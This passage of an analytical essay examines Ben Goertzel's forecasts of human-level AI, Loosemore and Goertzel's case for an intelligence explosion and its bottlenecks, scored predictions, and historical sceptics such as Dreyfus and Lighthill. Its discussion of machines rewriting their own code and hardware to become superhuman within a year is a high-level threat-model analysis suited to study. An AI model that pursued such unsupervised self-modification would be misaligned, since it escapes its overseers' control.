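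Proulx lists three objections by McDermott, all of which Goertzel found inadequate. One is that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was coming. This is true, but nobody can prove a claim about future technology, and Goertzel concedes the point by using scenarios himself. The objection weakens the case for Kurzweil's exact dates, but it does not affect whether self-improving machines are possible.

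McDermott also argued that researchers could copy a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence. In Goertzel's route, researchers would study the copies before trying to build anything better. A copy would be far easier to study than a living brain, because they could pause it, change one part and run it again. But they might still not understand it, just as engineers can read every number inside a large language model and still cannot explain much of what it does. Goertzel's position is therefore only partly convincing. Even if researchers did not understand the copies, they could run them faster or in greater numbers, but the copies might not be able to redesign themselves.

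Goertzel has a stronger reply to McDermott's claim that machines could not increase their abilities without limit. A singularity requires only that the limit be well above the human level, and there are good reasons to expect that it is. Goertzel told Shapira that the known laws of physics allow a given amount of matter to process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does. He added that evolution rarely produces the best possible design, giving the example of the cheetah, which runs very fast although nobody thinks physics forbids a faster runner. Even if the limit is high, machines might approach it slowly, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

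#### Parrots in a virtual world

Goertzel also argued, against Kurzweil, that human-level AI might not come from copying brains. He proposed that AI programs could develop in online virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people meet through animated characters. He imagined talking parrots, each with its own knowledge and habits. The designers would give them a program for learning language from context and a built-in motive to use it correctly, and thousands of human players would correct them as they talked.

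More humanlike characters, such as babies, could then explore the same world and learn from the same crowd. They would lack the inborn tendencies that help children learn but would have far more teachers than any child. Goertzel thought this might produce human-level AI before anyone could copy a whole brain, and that such machines would already have a place in human society when they became more intelligent than people.

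Goertzel was right that an AI unlike a human brain could learn language first, and that it could do so by drawing on huge numbers of people, as language models have since done. But their developers did not need virtual bodies or patient teachers, because text that people had already written was enough. In his interview with Shapira, Goertzel agreed that these models do not learn through life experience, and said that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI would gain its abilities. The success of language models weakens his case for the parrots, but not his broader point that there was more than one route.

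### Why Loosemore and Goertzel expect an explosion

The 2007 paper left much of the argument for rapid self-improvement undeveloped. Goertzel and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore took up that argument in an article that was posted online (Loosemore 2011) and then appeared as the book chapter *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel 2012). They leave aside whether anyone can build human-level AI and ask what would follow if someone did.

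The one essential condition in their argument is that the machine understands its own design and is good enough at research to improve it. A household robot of ordinary human intelligence would not qualify. In their account, the explosion begins when a well-qualified AGI begins doing research at an AGI laboratory. Until then, the speed of human thought limits progress.

Loosemore and Goertzel write 1H for human-level intelligence and count a rise from there to between 100H and 1,000H as an intelligence explosion. If the gain were purely in speed, a machine at 1,000H could do almost three years' thinking in a day. They set no time limit and would accept even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts. Getting from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings. They consider one case in which the first doubling takes five years and another in which it takes two months. If every later doubling took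 as long as the first, the whole climb would take about 50 years in the first case and about 20 months in the second. Both fit their definition, but only the faster one resembles what most people mean by an explosion.

#### The proposed bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel answer a list of possible bottlenecks that Anders Sandberg posted on the Extropy email list, and add one of their own.

Slow economic growth or a lack of investors might hold the machines back. The paper argues that a working AGI would attract money at once, and that governments would compete to develop it as they had to reach the Moon. This looks like the paper's best prediction. AGI research had little funding when it was written, and by 2026 some of the world's largest companies were spending heavily on it, before there was agreement that a human-level machine existed.

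An AI that wanted faster hardware would have to test new materials and processes, and some tests cannot be hurried. The authors point out that researchers often complain about a shortage of good scientists but seldom about how slowly physical processes run. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had run short of talent and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time. They conclude that greater intelligence would lead to quicker methods.

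This shows that experiments could go faster, but not that they could go a thousand times faster. Suppose a project spends 90 percent of its time on thinking and 10 percent on waiting for results. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project speeds up less than tenfold. Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede this when they say that 1,000H might bring a thousand years of science in one year, provided that experiments do not become a serious constraint.

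Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a machine that understood its own program but found it too complicated to improve could still move to hardware that runs a thousand times faster. They also expect an AI to be better than people at programming, because it could connect directly to programming tools.

The forum post *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* objects that the paper says too little about computational complexity. Computer scientists suspect that many problems have no efficient general solution. If each extra component doubled the work of finding the best design, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more components. The objection is not decisive, because engineers usually settle for a good design rather than the best one. But the paper's alternative, new hardware, requires the slow experiments it has just discussed. If software is hard to improve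 and experiments are slow, progress in one area may not make up for the lack of it in the other.

**Computing hardware.** The first AGI might need a supercomputer, and companies could build hundreds of those in a couple of years but not a million. That would limit copying, which is one of an AGI's main advantages over people. A human expert takes decades to train, whereas a laboratory could make as many copies of an expert AGI as it had computers to run them. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that needing supercomputers would slow the start, but they expect costs to fall and the copies to help design cheaper machines.

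Bandwidth and the speed of light might limit communication within a group of AIs or between the parts of a single one. The authors think a group could avoid most delays by dividing up its work. They are less sure about a single machine, because a larger working memory might need connections between all its parts, and the number of connections would grow very quickly. But signals in the brain are slow, at about one per millisecond, so they think speed could increase a thousandfold before either limit becomes a problem.

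Some physicists have suggested that the brain depends on quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot reproduce efficiently. Loosemore and Goertzel see no evidence for this. They say that if the suggestion were true, engineers would have to develop quantum computers first, and the intelligence explosion would come a little later.

The answers on money, the speed of light and quantum computing are persuasive, but the argument depends mostly on those about experiments and software, which are much less secure. The authors' confidence is also hard to reconcile with their own caveats. Near the beginning, they say that the factors interact in too many ways for any reliable conclusion, but by the end they think the step from a self-understanding AGI to an intelligence explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

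#### Bishop's reply

The futurist Peter Bishop, whose reply accompanies the chapter, challenges the condition that the machine must understand itself. He argues that people do not understand their own minds and might create an AGI without understanding it either. He gives the example of a large neural network, which learns from data and has no readable program that explains its decisions. Such a machine could be as intelligent as a person without knowing how to improve itself.

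The objection has become more relevant since 2012, because the leading AI systems are now large neural networks. But improving a network doesn't require that much understanding. Engineers have made each generation better than the last by changing training methods, data and chips, without knowing what most of the connections do. A machine with those engineers' skills could do the same, but it would have to work by trial and error, so slow experiments would again be a problem.

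Bishop also complains that the authors never define an explosive rate. He notes that people took some 50,000 years to produce an artificial mind, and that this one case gives little reason to expect the next step soon. Goertzel has since given a more definite answer.

### From human level to superhuman within a year

In 2001 Goertzel thought that a machine that had begun rewriting itself would probably take years, rather than hours, to become superhuman. He has since shortened that estimate, telling Shapira that a human-level AGI, which he thinks likely by about 2029, would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and far more so after another year or two.

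Goertzel believes the early gains would come from software, because an AGI could rewrite its own programs to use the same hardware ten to a hundred times more efficiently. As evidence, he cites language models' existing skill in programming and mathematics, and the inefficiency of ordinary software such as Linux. Meanwhile, the AGI would adapt existing chip factories to make processors that suited it better, which might bring another hundredfold improvement in a year or two. Entirely new kinds of hardware could follow.

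Goertzel gives only one reason why the first stage should take months rather than a week. A sensible machine would be careful about changing itself, just as a person who could alter his own brain with a soldering iron would hesitate. Goertzel considers this caution desirable, and he fears an arms race in which American and Chinese machines each have to modify themselves faster than the other. His timetable therefore depends partly on people behaving as he hopes. Owners racing a rival would have a strong reason to remove their machine's caution.

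Goertzel's estimate of a ten- to hundredfold gain in efficiency is less certain than he makes it sound. Operating systems are wasteful, but they account for little of the work of running a large neural network. Most of that work is arithmetic that engineers have already tried hard to speed up, so the gain would have to come from better methods of learning and reasoning. Greater efficiency would also bring faster thinking or more copies of the system rather than deeper thinking, which Goertzel and Loosemore judged in 2011 to be harder to achieve.

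Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Goertzel recalls telling him that he had underestimated how fast progress would become once machines could revise their own code and build their own hardware. Kurzweil's forecast implies an average tenfold gain every two and a half years. At that rate, the software gains Goertzel expects would equal two and a half to five years of progress in one year or less, and better chips would add another five years' worth soon afterwards.

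Goertzel and Kurzweil are timing different events, however. Goertzel's software and chip improvements multiply to a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. At Kurzweil's rate, computing becomes more than two million times cheaper between 2029 and 2045, and he waits that long because he sets a billionfold threshold for the singularity. Goertzel would speak of superintelligence long before then. Much of the gap between Goertzel's one year and Kurzweil's sixteen comes from this difference in definition, and the rest comes from a disagreement about whether AI would speed up the trend or only continue it.

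### Language models as a component

Goertzel thinks language models will be useful in the first AGI but will not be its core. He describes them as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that a larger system could consult. This puts him between researchers who expect larger language models to become AGI with a few additions and critics such as Yann LeCun, who considers them a detour.

His main objection is that language models themselves, unlike brains, do not keep learning while in use. Developers train a model, fix its internal settings and then release it. If they simply kept training it on new material, it might lose old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Companies work around this by storing notes outside the model, but Goertzel thinks this will not be enough. He also says that language models are weak at connecting their statements to reality and at creative work, because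 they recombine what people have already written. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reports that, writing about OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, he called such models "vastly inferior to a one year old human child" in these basic aspects of open-ended thought.

In the OpenBGI essay, Goertzel adds that progress from larger models has flattened over the last two generations. He says that ten times as much computing for training now brings roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, which he does not name. This figure alone does not show a slowdown, because he does not say how much improvement a tenfold increase brought before.

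The strongest evidence against him came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Goertzel had forecast in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* that AI would contribute to famous unsolved problems during the year. But the contribution came from the line of systems whose originality he doubts, and a new mathematical result is hard to dismiss as a shallow mixture of old ones.

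Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. The test covers exploration, modelling the environment, setting goals and planning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are close to the abilities that Goertzel says language models lack. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry notes forward, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

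The difference between those scores gives Goertzel some support, since software around the model contributed substantially. He told Shapira that developers already combine language models with memory, code interpreters and programs that check proofs. But his position becomes hard to test if every success of a language model with tools counts as a success for combined systems, because no such result could then show that the language model is the core. Continual learning is a better test, because he has said clearly that fixed models cannot do it well, and Astra's scores do not settle whether they can. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of general intelligence.

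Goertzel has a financial interest in this account. He founded SingularityNET, which develops infrastructure for Hyperon and belongs to an alliance with its own digital token, and he is setting up OpenBGI Labs to sell products based on the approach. His essay on the limits of language models ends with an appeal for investors and partners. The 2001 account of Webmind, which predicted exponentially growing intelligence, also said that the team was looking for money. OpenAI also profits from favourable claims about its model Astra, but ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra. Goertzel's essay lists Hyperon's parts but gives no test results for the whole system.

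## Goertzel's dated forecasts and what happened

Ben Goertzel has been forecasting human-level AI since his Webmind years. His dates fall into three groups: around 2005, between 2012 and 2020, and mostly between 2027 and 2030. The dates in the first two groups have passed without AGI. But Goertzel made most of those forecasts conditional on an effort or funding that he says never came, so they are harder to judge than Kurzweil's.

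### Webmind's short term

While Webmind was still in business, Goertzel wrote in *History and Current Status of the Webmind AI Engine Project* that his team was seriously trying to create "a truly intelligent computer program, in the short term", but he gave no date there. A week after the company closed, he admitted in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) that the work had taken longer than he first projected, and that the team had realized only around 2000 that it might take several years.

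The same essay describes two moments when the team thought it was close to its goal. The first came in 1999, when the separate parts of the program began to work together. The program then grew so unwieldy that the programmers rewrote its core from scratch. The second came at the end of 2000, when they had written nearly all the code and were ready to start teaching the system. Early in 2001 they finished the first complete version and found it hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it was too slow for the experiments needed to find good values for them.

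Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel still called the system three-quarters finished. One of his engineers had just rewritten the most important parts of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines of a faster language, and Goertzel expected this and other changes to make the system several orders of magnitude faster.

That month he also published his first dated forecast, in *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001). He expected to finish a first version within 18 to 24 months if the team found new funding. He thought this version would be "significantly stupider than humans overall", but that one able to compete with people might follow within a couple of years, or by about 2005. The funding did not come, and Goertzel and his colleagues worked on Webmind's successor, Novamente, mostly in their spare time. 2005 passed without a human-level machine.

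### The countdown to 2016

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning one that turns out well for people. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". At the 2009 summit he said he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Its blogger reminded readers that the original ten years had applied only if people really tried. Goertzel ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

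Goertzel now remembers the forecast a little differently. He told Shapira that the talks were called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", which refers to human-level AGI, an earlier event than a singularity. The difference is small by his own reckoning, since he expects human-level AGI to lead quickly to a singularity.

In a talk for a Terasem journal, Goertzel (2007) also said people could "quite possibly" build powerful AGI by 2020 with the methods of computer science, if there was a concerted effort to fund the field. He admitted choosing the year partly because "twenty, twenty" had a nice ring to it. He thought his Novamente project could build it in five years with enough funding if everything went right. If researchers had to wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain, he expected AGI around 2040.

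In 2007, Goertzel gave 2016 as a date for the singularity and 2020 for the AGI that was supposed to come before it. The two dates are compatible only if he assumed a much greater effort for the 2016 one. In the same Terasem talk, he said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and noted that even Microsoft could not say how long its next version of Windows would take. The OpenCog project, which grew out of Novamente, published a timeline in 2011 that ended with "full-on human level AGI" between 2019 and 2021, but those years also passed without it.

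### The forecasts since 2020

Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that Goertzel expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years and superhuman AGI less than three years later. He thought it "fairly likely" that his own company would reach human level in five to seven years, given reasonable funding.

By 2023 Goertzel's range had narrowed. The Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute lists a talk he gave that year as "AGI is 5 Years Away!", and SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023) gives his July estimate as three to seven years. He next estimated three to eight years in an interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. In that interview he defined AGI as a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day", a higher standard than average human intelligence.

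On 1 March 2024 Goertzel told a conference in Panama that AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could arrive in 2027. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024) lists his three reasons: Kurzweil's projections, the rapid improvement of language models, and his own work on Hyperon. These reasons are weaker than they may seem, because the first is another person's forecast, the second concerns systems that he says will not become AGI by themselves, and the third is a design that was still unproven. Goertzel added that he could be wrong and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits.

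Goertzel gave 2027–28 as his best guess in a January 2026 article on the technology news site IT Brief UK. His other forecasts from that year are slightly later. Mint's *AI-proof your future with these 3 skills* reports that he told *Forbes* human-level AI was two or three years away. In the debate with Shapira, he accepted Kurzweil's date of 2029 but said AGI might come in 2027 or not until 2032.

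The table brings these forecasts together. It assumes that no existing system is already AGI, which some people in the industry now dispute.

| Made | Forecast | Condition | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2001 | A "truly intelligent computer program, in the short term" | None stated | Not stated | Wrong |
| April 2001 | A version competitive with humans, about two years after a first version | New funding | About 4 years | Condition failed; no AGI by 2005 |
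| 2006, 2007, 2009 | A positive singularity by 2016 | "If we really, really try" | 10, 9 and 7 years | Condition failed, on his account; no singularity |
| 2007 | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything going right | 5 years | Condition failed; no AGI by 2012 |
| 2007 | Powerful AGI "quite possibly" by 2020 | A concerted funding effort | 13 years | Condition disputable; no AGI by 2020 |
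| 2007 | AGI by emulating the brain around 2040 | No other route gets there first | 33 years | Open |
| 2020 | Human-level AGI | None stated | 5–20 years | Open until 2040 |
| 2020 | Human-level AGI from his own company | "Reasonable funding" | 5–7 years | Open until 2027 |
| 2023 | AGI | None stated | 5 years, then 3–7 | Open until 2028–2030 |
| March 2024 | AGI, likeliest in 2029 or 2030 | None stated | 5–6 years | Open |
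| January 2026 | AGI, best guess 2027–28 | None stated | 1–2 years | Open |
| 2026, with Shapira | AGI in about 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None stated | About 3 years | Open |

### Whether the horizon shrank

Goertzel's forecasts do not quite fit the common criticism that AGI is always the same number of years away. Between 2006 and 2009 he kept to 2016, so the predicted wait shortened by a year each year. It has also shortened since 2023, because his central dates have stayed between 2027 and 2030.

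In 2001 Goertzel expected a human-level machine in about four years, and in 2026 he expected one in about three. Over those 25 years, his predicted date became about 24 years later. It changed in two jumps, the first after 2005 had passed and the second some time between 2009 and 2020.

Goertzel's forecasts for his own projects are more uniform. He gave about four years for Webmind's engine in 2001, five for Novamente in 2007, and five to seven for Hyperon in 2020, each depending on funding. Short forecasts that depend on funding are common among people seeking investors, who seldom pay for a result twenty years away, but his could also come from sincere optimism about his own designs. Either way, they deserve less weight than his forecasts for the field as a whole.

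### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

Goertzel forecast a singularity by 2016 on the condition that the world really tried, so he would have been wrong if it had tried and none had come. He says the world did not try, which makes the forecast void. That is fair, but such a condition makes it easy for a forecaster to avoid ever being wrong.

A common way of scoring forecasts squares the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If Goertzel had given an 80 percent chance of a singularity by 2016 on the condition that the world tried, he would have scored 0.04 if it came and 0.64 if it did not. Because the world did not try, he would get no score. A forecaster can therefore predict almost anything without risking a bad score by attaching a condition he expects to fail.

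The remedy is to forecast the condition as well. Suppose he had put the chance of a serious effort at 10 percent, and the chance of a singularity without one at 5 percent. His overall forecast would have been

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

or one chance in eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how a speaker can believe in "ten years if we really try" and still think a singularity within ten years very unlikely. An audience that remembers only the ten years will get the wrong idea. Goertzel did say in 2007 that the funding effort was not happening, so he was open about the condition, but he did not say how likely it was to change.

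On this basis, only Webmind's "short term" is a clear miss among Goertzel's own forecasts. Those for 2005, 2012 and 2016 are void, and the ones since 2020 are still open. The forecast for 2020 is in doubt because "quite possibly" is hard to refute and it is unclear whether the forecast's condition failed. Goertzel's record is therefore too thin to give much reason to trust his current dates or to think they must be wrong.

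A late test of the 2006 claim may also be possible. If the world began trying when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the ten years will end in 2032, the later end of the range Goertzel gave Shapira. AGI by then would only weakly support his view that ten years of effort is enough, because researchers in 2022 started with much faster computers and sixteen more years of research than those in 2006.

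### Whether the world was trying

Shapira suggested to Goertzel that his forecast had been a decade early. Goertzel replied that "the species" had not tried to build AGI until ChatGPT startled the people who controlled the money. Now trillion-dollar companies are working on AGI and governments are making policy for it. He thinks this still falls short of an American Manhattan Project, though the largest companies are doing something close to one.

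In 2007 Goertzel had seemed to want much less. Novamente had three full-time employees and was about 40 percent complete, and he thought that enough money could finish the job in five years. His earlier company, Webmind, had employed 130 people at its peak, including 60 in Brazil, and about 50 scientists and engineers worked on its AI project. The project failed for technical as well as financial reasons, because the program was too slow to teach before the money ran out. The company had only three years and spent much of its effort on products for predicting markets and sorting documents. Still, the one period when Goertzel had substantial funding does not suggest that money was all he lacked.

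Computing prices are another way to judge what a serious effort would have needed. Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. On the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, that much computing would have cost about $2.2 billion in 2001 and about $150,000 in 2016. If his estimate is roughly right, Webmind could not have bought enough hardware. By 2016 a determined government could have bought it even at a thousand times the curve's price, or about $150 million. Hardware costs therefore don't rule out Goertzel's claim about 2016, but training a mind may take far more computing than running one, and nobody had the software.

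Goertzel's own comments from 2020 are harder to reconcile with the claim that nobody tried before ChatGPT. Mind Matters raised the cases of two well-funded companies, Google's DeepMind and the Microsoft-backed OpenAI, which released ChatGPT two years later. Goertzel complained that they were wasting their money on "intellectual dead ends", so he thought then that rich companies were trying, but in the wrong way.

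If Goertzel counts money spent on approaches he disagrees with as "really trying", the effort began before ChatGPT, and his forecast for 2020 starts to look wrong. If he counts only money spent on the right approach, he should exclude most of today's spending too, because he does not expect language models to be the core of an AGI. He could answer that spending is now on a much larger scale, and that language models are at least a useful part of an AGI. That answer is reasonable, but it requires a threshold for "really trying", which he did not set in advance.

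The success of language models supports the general claim that more effort brings faster progress, but it does not show that Novamente would have worked. Goertzel's designs have not had a comparable test, because no one has spent nearly as much money on them as on language models.

When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to meet the 2029 date, Goertzel answered that the curves already included people's willingness to invest. He said that investors put money into a technology only after it has proved itself, and that past trends in computing reflect that habit. This is a good explanation, but it counts against his own method. If investors behave that way, he had reason to expect in 2006 that the world would not try, and a forecast of what would actually happen would have given a date well after 2016.

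### The nine predictions for 2026

In his January article on IT Brief UK, Goertzel made nine predictions for the year. Most have several parts, so their grades depend on which parts count. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich grades each prediction in his annual *State of AI Report* on all its conditions rather than the easiest one, and that by this rule he counted two of his ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The table applies the same rule to Goertzel's predictions.

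| | Prediction for 2026 | What anyone could check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistants with long-term memory that act on a user's goals | Memory between sessions; independent action | Partly right |
| 2 | AI art with "genuine novelty" | Nothing definite | Too vague |
| 3 | Trustworthy answers about business data | An error rate, but he gives none | Too vague |
| 4 | AI contributions to longstanding unsolved mathematics | New results on known problems | Right |
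| 5 | Coherent long-form animation | Clips longer than eight seconds | Open; partly checkable |
| 6 | Agents that genuinely help to run organisations | Nothing definite | Too vague |
| 7 | Humanoid robots that do simple tasks in homes and offices | Fetching objects and opening doors | Open; partly checkable |
| 8 | "Real progress" in translating neglected languages | Nothing without a starting point | Too vague |
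| 9 | AGI "possible, not probable" | Only the probability, over many forecasts | Not gradable alone |

The prediction about mathematics is the clear success because of GPT-6 Astra's work on prime gaps, which Axios reported, and on other open problems. Goertzel said only that progress might "possibly" include the Clay Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, so that part of the prediction could not have failed.

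The first prediction is partly right on Goertzel's own evidence. He told Shapira that Claude can carry material from one session to another and that OpenAI's products do so less reliably. Developers also build programs in which a language model works through a task in repeated steps. But Goertzel had predicted assistants with "genuine cognitive architecture", and he still regards the memory that companies add to language models as a workaround.

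His remarks to Shapira are also evidence against the second prediction. He said that nobody in the leading companies is trying to solve the problem of creativity, because they can make plenty of money without it. He had expected that 2026 would bring art so original that the difference would be "unmistakable", and that it would surprise even the people who built the systems. Whether the originality is unmistakable depends on taste, and surprising the builders is much too easy a test, since programmers have always been surprised by their own programs.

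Goertzel could easily have made some of these predictions specific enough to check. For example, he wrote that robots would "reliably fetch items". He could have predicted that by the end of December a company would be selling a humanoid robot that could fetch a named object from another room in nine out of ten attempts, in homes it had never entered. For business data, he could have given a maximum error rate on a published set of questions. For translation, he would have had to name some languages and say how well existing systems handled them in January.

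The ninth prediction called AGI itself "possible, not probable". That implies a chance below one-half, so it is consistent with AGI arriving that year or not. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man gave a definition or a test. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not a neutral judge, but its objection also applies to his own prediction. He wrote only that AGI would be "human-level" and would rapidly transform every field it touched. His best guess of 2027–28 is easier to check, provided he says beforehand what would count as AGI.

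## The case that human-level machine intelligence is far off

People who doubt that human-level machines are near make three claims that are easy to confuse. Some say that no machine, or at least no digital computer, will ever reach human level. Others say that the methods of their day will not get there. Others say only that it will take a long time. A human-level computer would refute the first claim, but it would refute the second only if its builders had used those methods. The third is as hard to check as a forecast of "soon" unless the sceptic gives a date.

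### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first detailed critique of AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had hired him to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. As Brey (2001) recounts, Dreyfus concluded that they were on the wrong track, and RAND released his report over their objections.

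In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern across the field of dramatic success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulties. For example, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still could not choose the right word from context. Dreyfus thought the early successes were a poor guide to what would follow, and wrote that by the field's own definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

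He explained the pattern by three human abilities that he thought programs lacked.

- **Fringe consciousness** is the background awareness that draws a person's attention to what matters.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental** means seeing the structure of a problem before working through its steps.
- **Tolerance of ambiguity** means understanding something from its context without first listing every possible meaning.

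Dreyfus's example of fringe consciousness was a chess player who thought aloud for Newell and Simon. The player first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out". Newell and his colleagues had estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus also questioned whether the player had checked them unconsciously. If his unconscious counting was fast and accurate, Dreyfus asked, why would he switch to slow, conscious counting once he had seen the rook?

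Simon and his colleagues had also written a program that planned solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor details. They had themselves sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, the programmers had supplied the insight the program was supposed to explain.

Dreyfus thought more rules would not help. Someone who hears "the soup is too hot for the baby, so give it to me" knows at once that "it" means the soup. A rule-based program has to determine which facts about soup and babies are relevant. Relevance depends on the situation, but the program has to identify the situation from the facts. A rule for recognising situations would itself need a rule for when to apply it. Dreyfus concluded that real progress on such tasks would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human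 brain.

### Dreyfus and chess

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, though many people remember him as saying that computers would never play chess. His description was fair, as Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. But he also argued that good chess required fringe consciousness and that digital computers could not have it, which implied that they would not get much further.

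A program called MacHack soon beat Dreyfus himself, a defeat that he admitted "a trifle gracelessly", according to a review of his later book in The New York Review of Books. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion by counting out some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess this way, but he was wrong to assume that a machine would have to play as people do. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero undermined the rest of his argument. It ran on digital hardware and used a neural network to pick out a few promising moves before searching further, which is close to zeroing in.

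In the most careful review of Dreyfus's predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call his work "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and his reasons were often right too, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. They think his main mistake was taking his claims too far. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014, computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages well enough to follow, and win *Jeopardy!* despite its wordplay.

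Dreyfus later said that he had never called these achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this, because they think forecasters should be judged by what they wrote at the time. Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth than the experts, but Armstrong and colleagues also point out that readers in 1965 had good reasons to ignore an outsider who contradicted the experts.

Hubert Dreyfus's criticism holds up best as a claim about method. He and his brother Stuart later contrasted two schools of AI. One treated thinking as symbol manipulation and relied on logic, while the other simulated neural networks and relied on learning and statistics. Dreyfus had aimed his 1965 attack at the symbolic school, and *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* notes that he did not expect researchers to abandon its methods. In 2007 he said he had won because they had given up.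 That was largely true of the symbolic programme, but neural networks would soon succeed at many of the tasks on which it had failed, including interpreting ambiguous sentences.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, gave a more mathematical reason for doubt. The Science Research Council, which funded British research, had asked him to survey the field. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from researchers. He thought the main general cause of the field's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the "combinatorial explosion".

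Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves in each position. A program that looks two turns ahead for each player has to check 30⁴ sequences, or 810,000. Looking three turns ahead raises the number to 30⁶, or 729 million. A computer 900 times faster can therefore search only one turn further for each player. Lighthill argued that in theorem proving this growth quickly cancelled out any gain from better computers.

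Programmers could narrow the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but Lighthill objected that these rules contained human knowledge about each problem. A program searching for a route to a goal, for example, needed a person's estimate of how close each intermediate step was to the goal. Dendral, one of the most successful programs of the time, worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements because its designers had given it a lot of detailed chemistry. That knowledge was useless in other fields. On this view, a machine with general intelligence would need people to collect and enter knowledge about almost everything.

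Lighthill's report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill had spent only two months on his survey, and John McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. McCarthy was not neutral either, since he was one of the founders of the field.

Lighthill's mathematics is sound, but it applies only to programs that search through most of the possibilities. He did not foresee that machines could learn their own heuristics. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Language models are a less clear case, because their knowledge comes from text that people wrote. But nobody has to enter that knowledge by hand for each new field, a task that seemed hopeless in 1973.

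### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenge Kurzweil's date of 2045. They accept that a singularity might happen one day but think it will be "a very long time coming". In their view, nobody can write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

They expect that understanding to come slowly because of what they call the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is an extreme case. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so it is nothing like a computer with billions of identical transistors. The brake would work against the acceleration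 Kurzweil relies on, though it need not stop progress.

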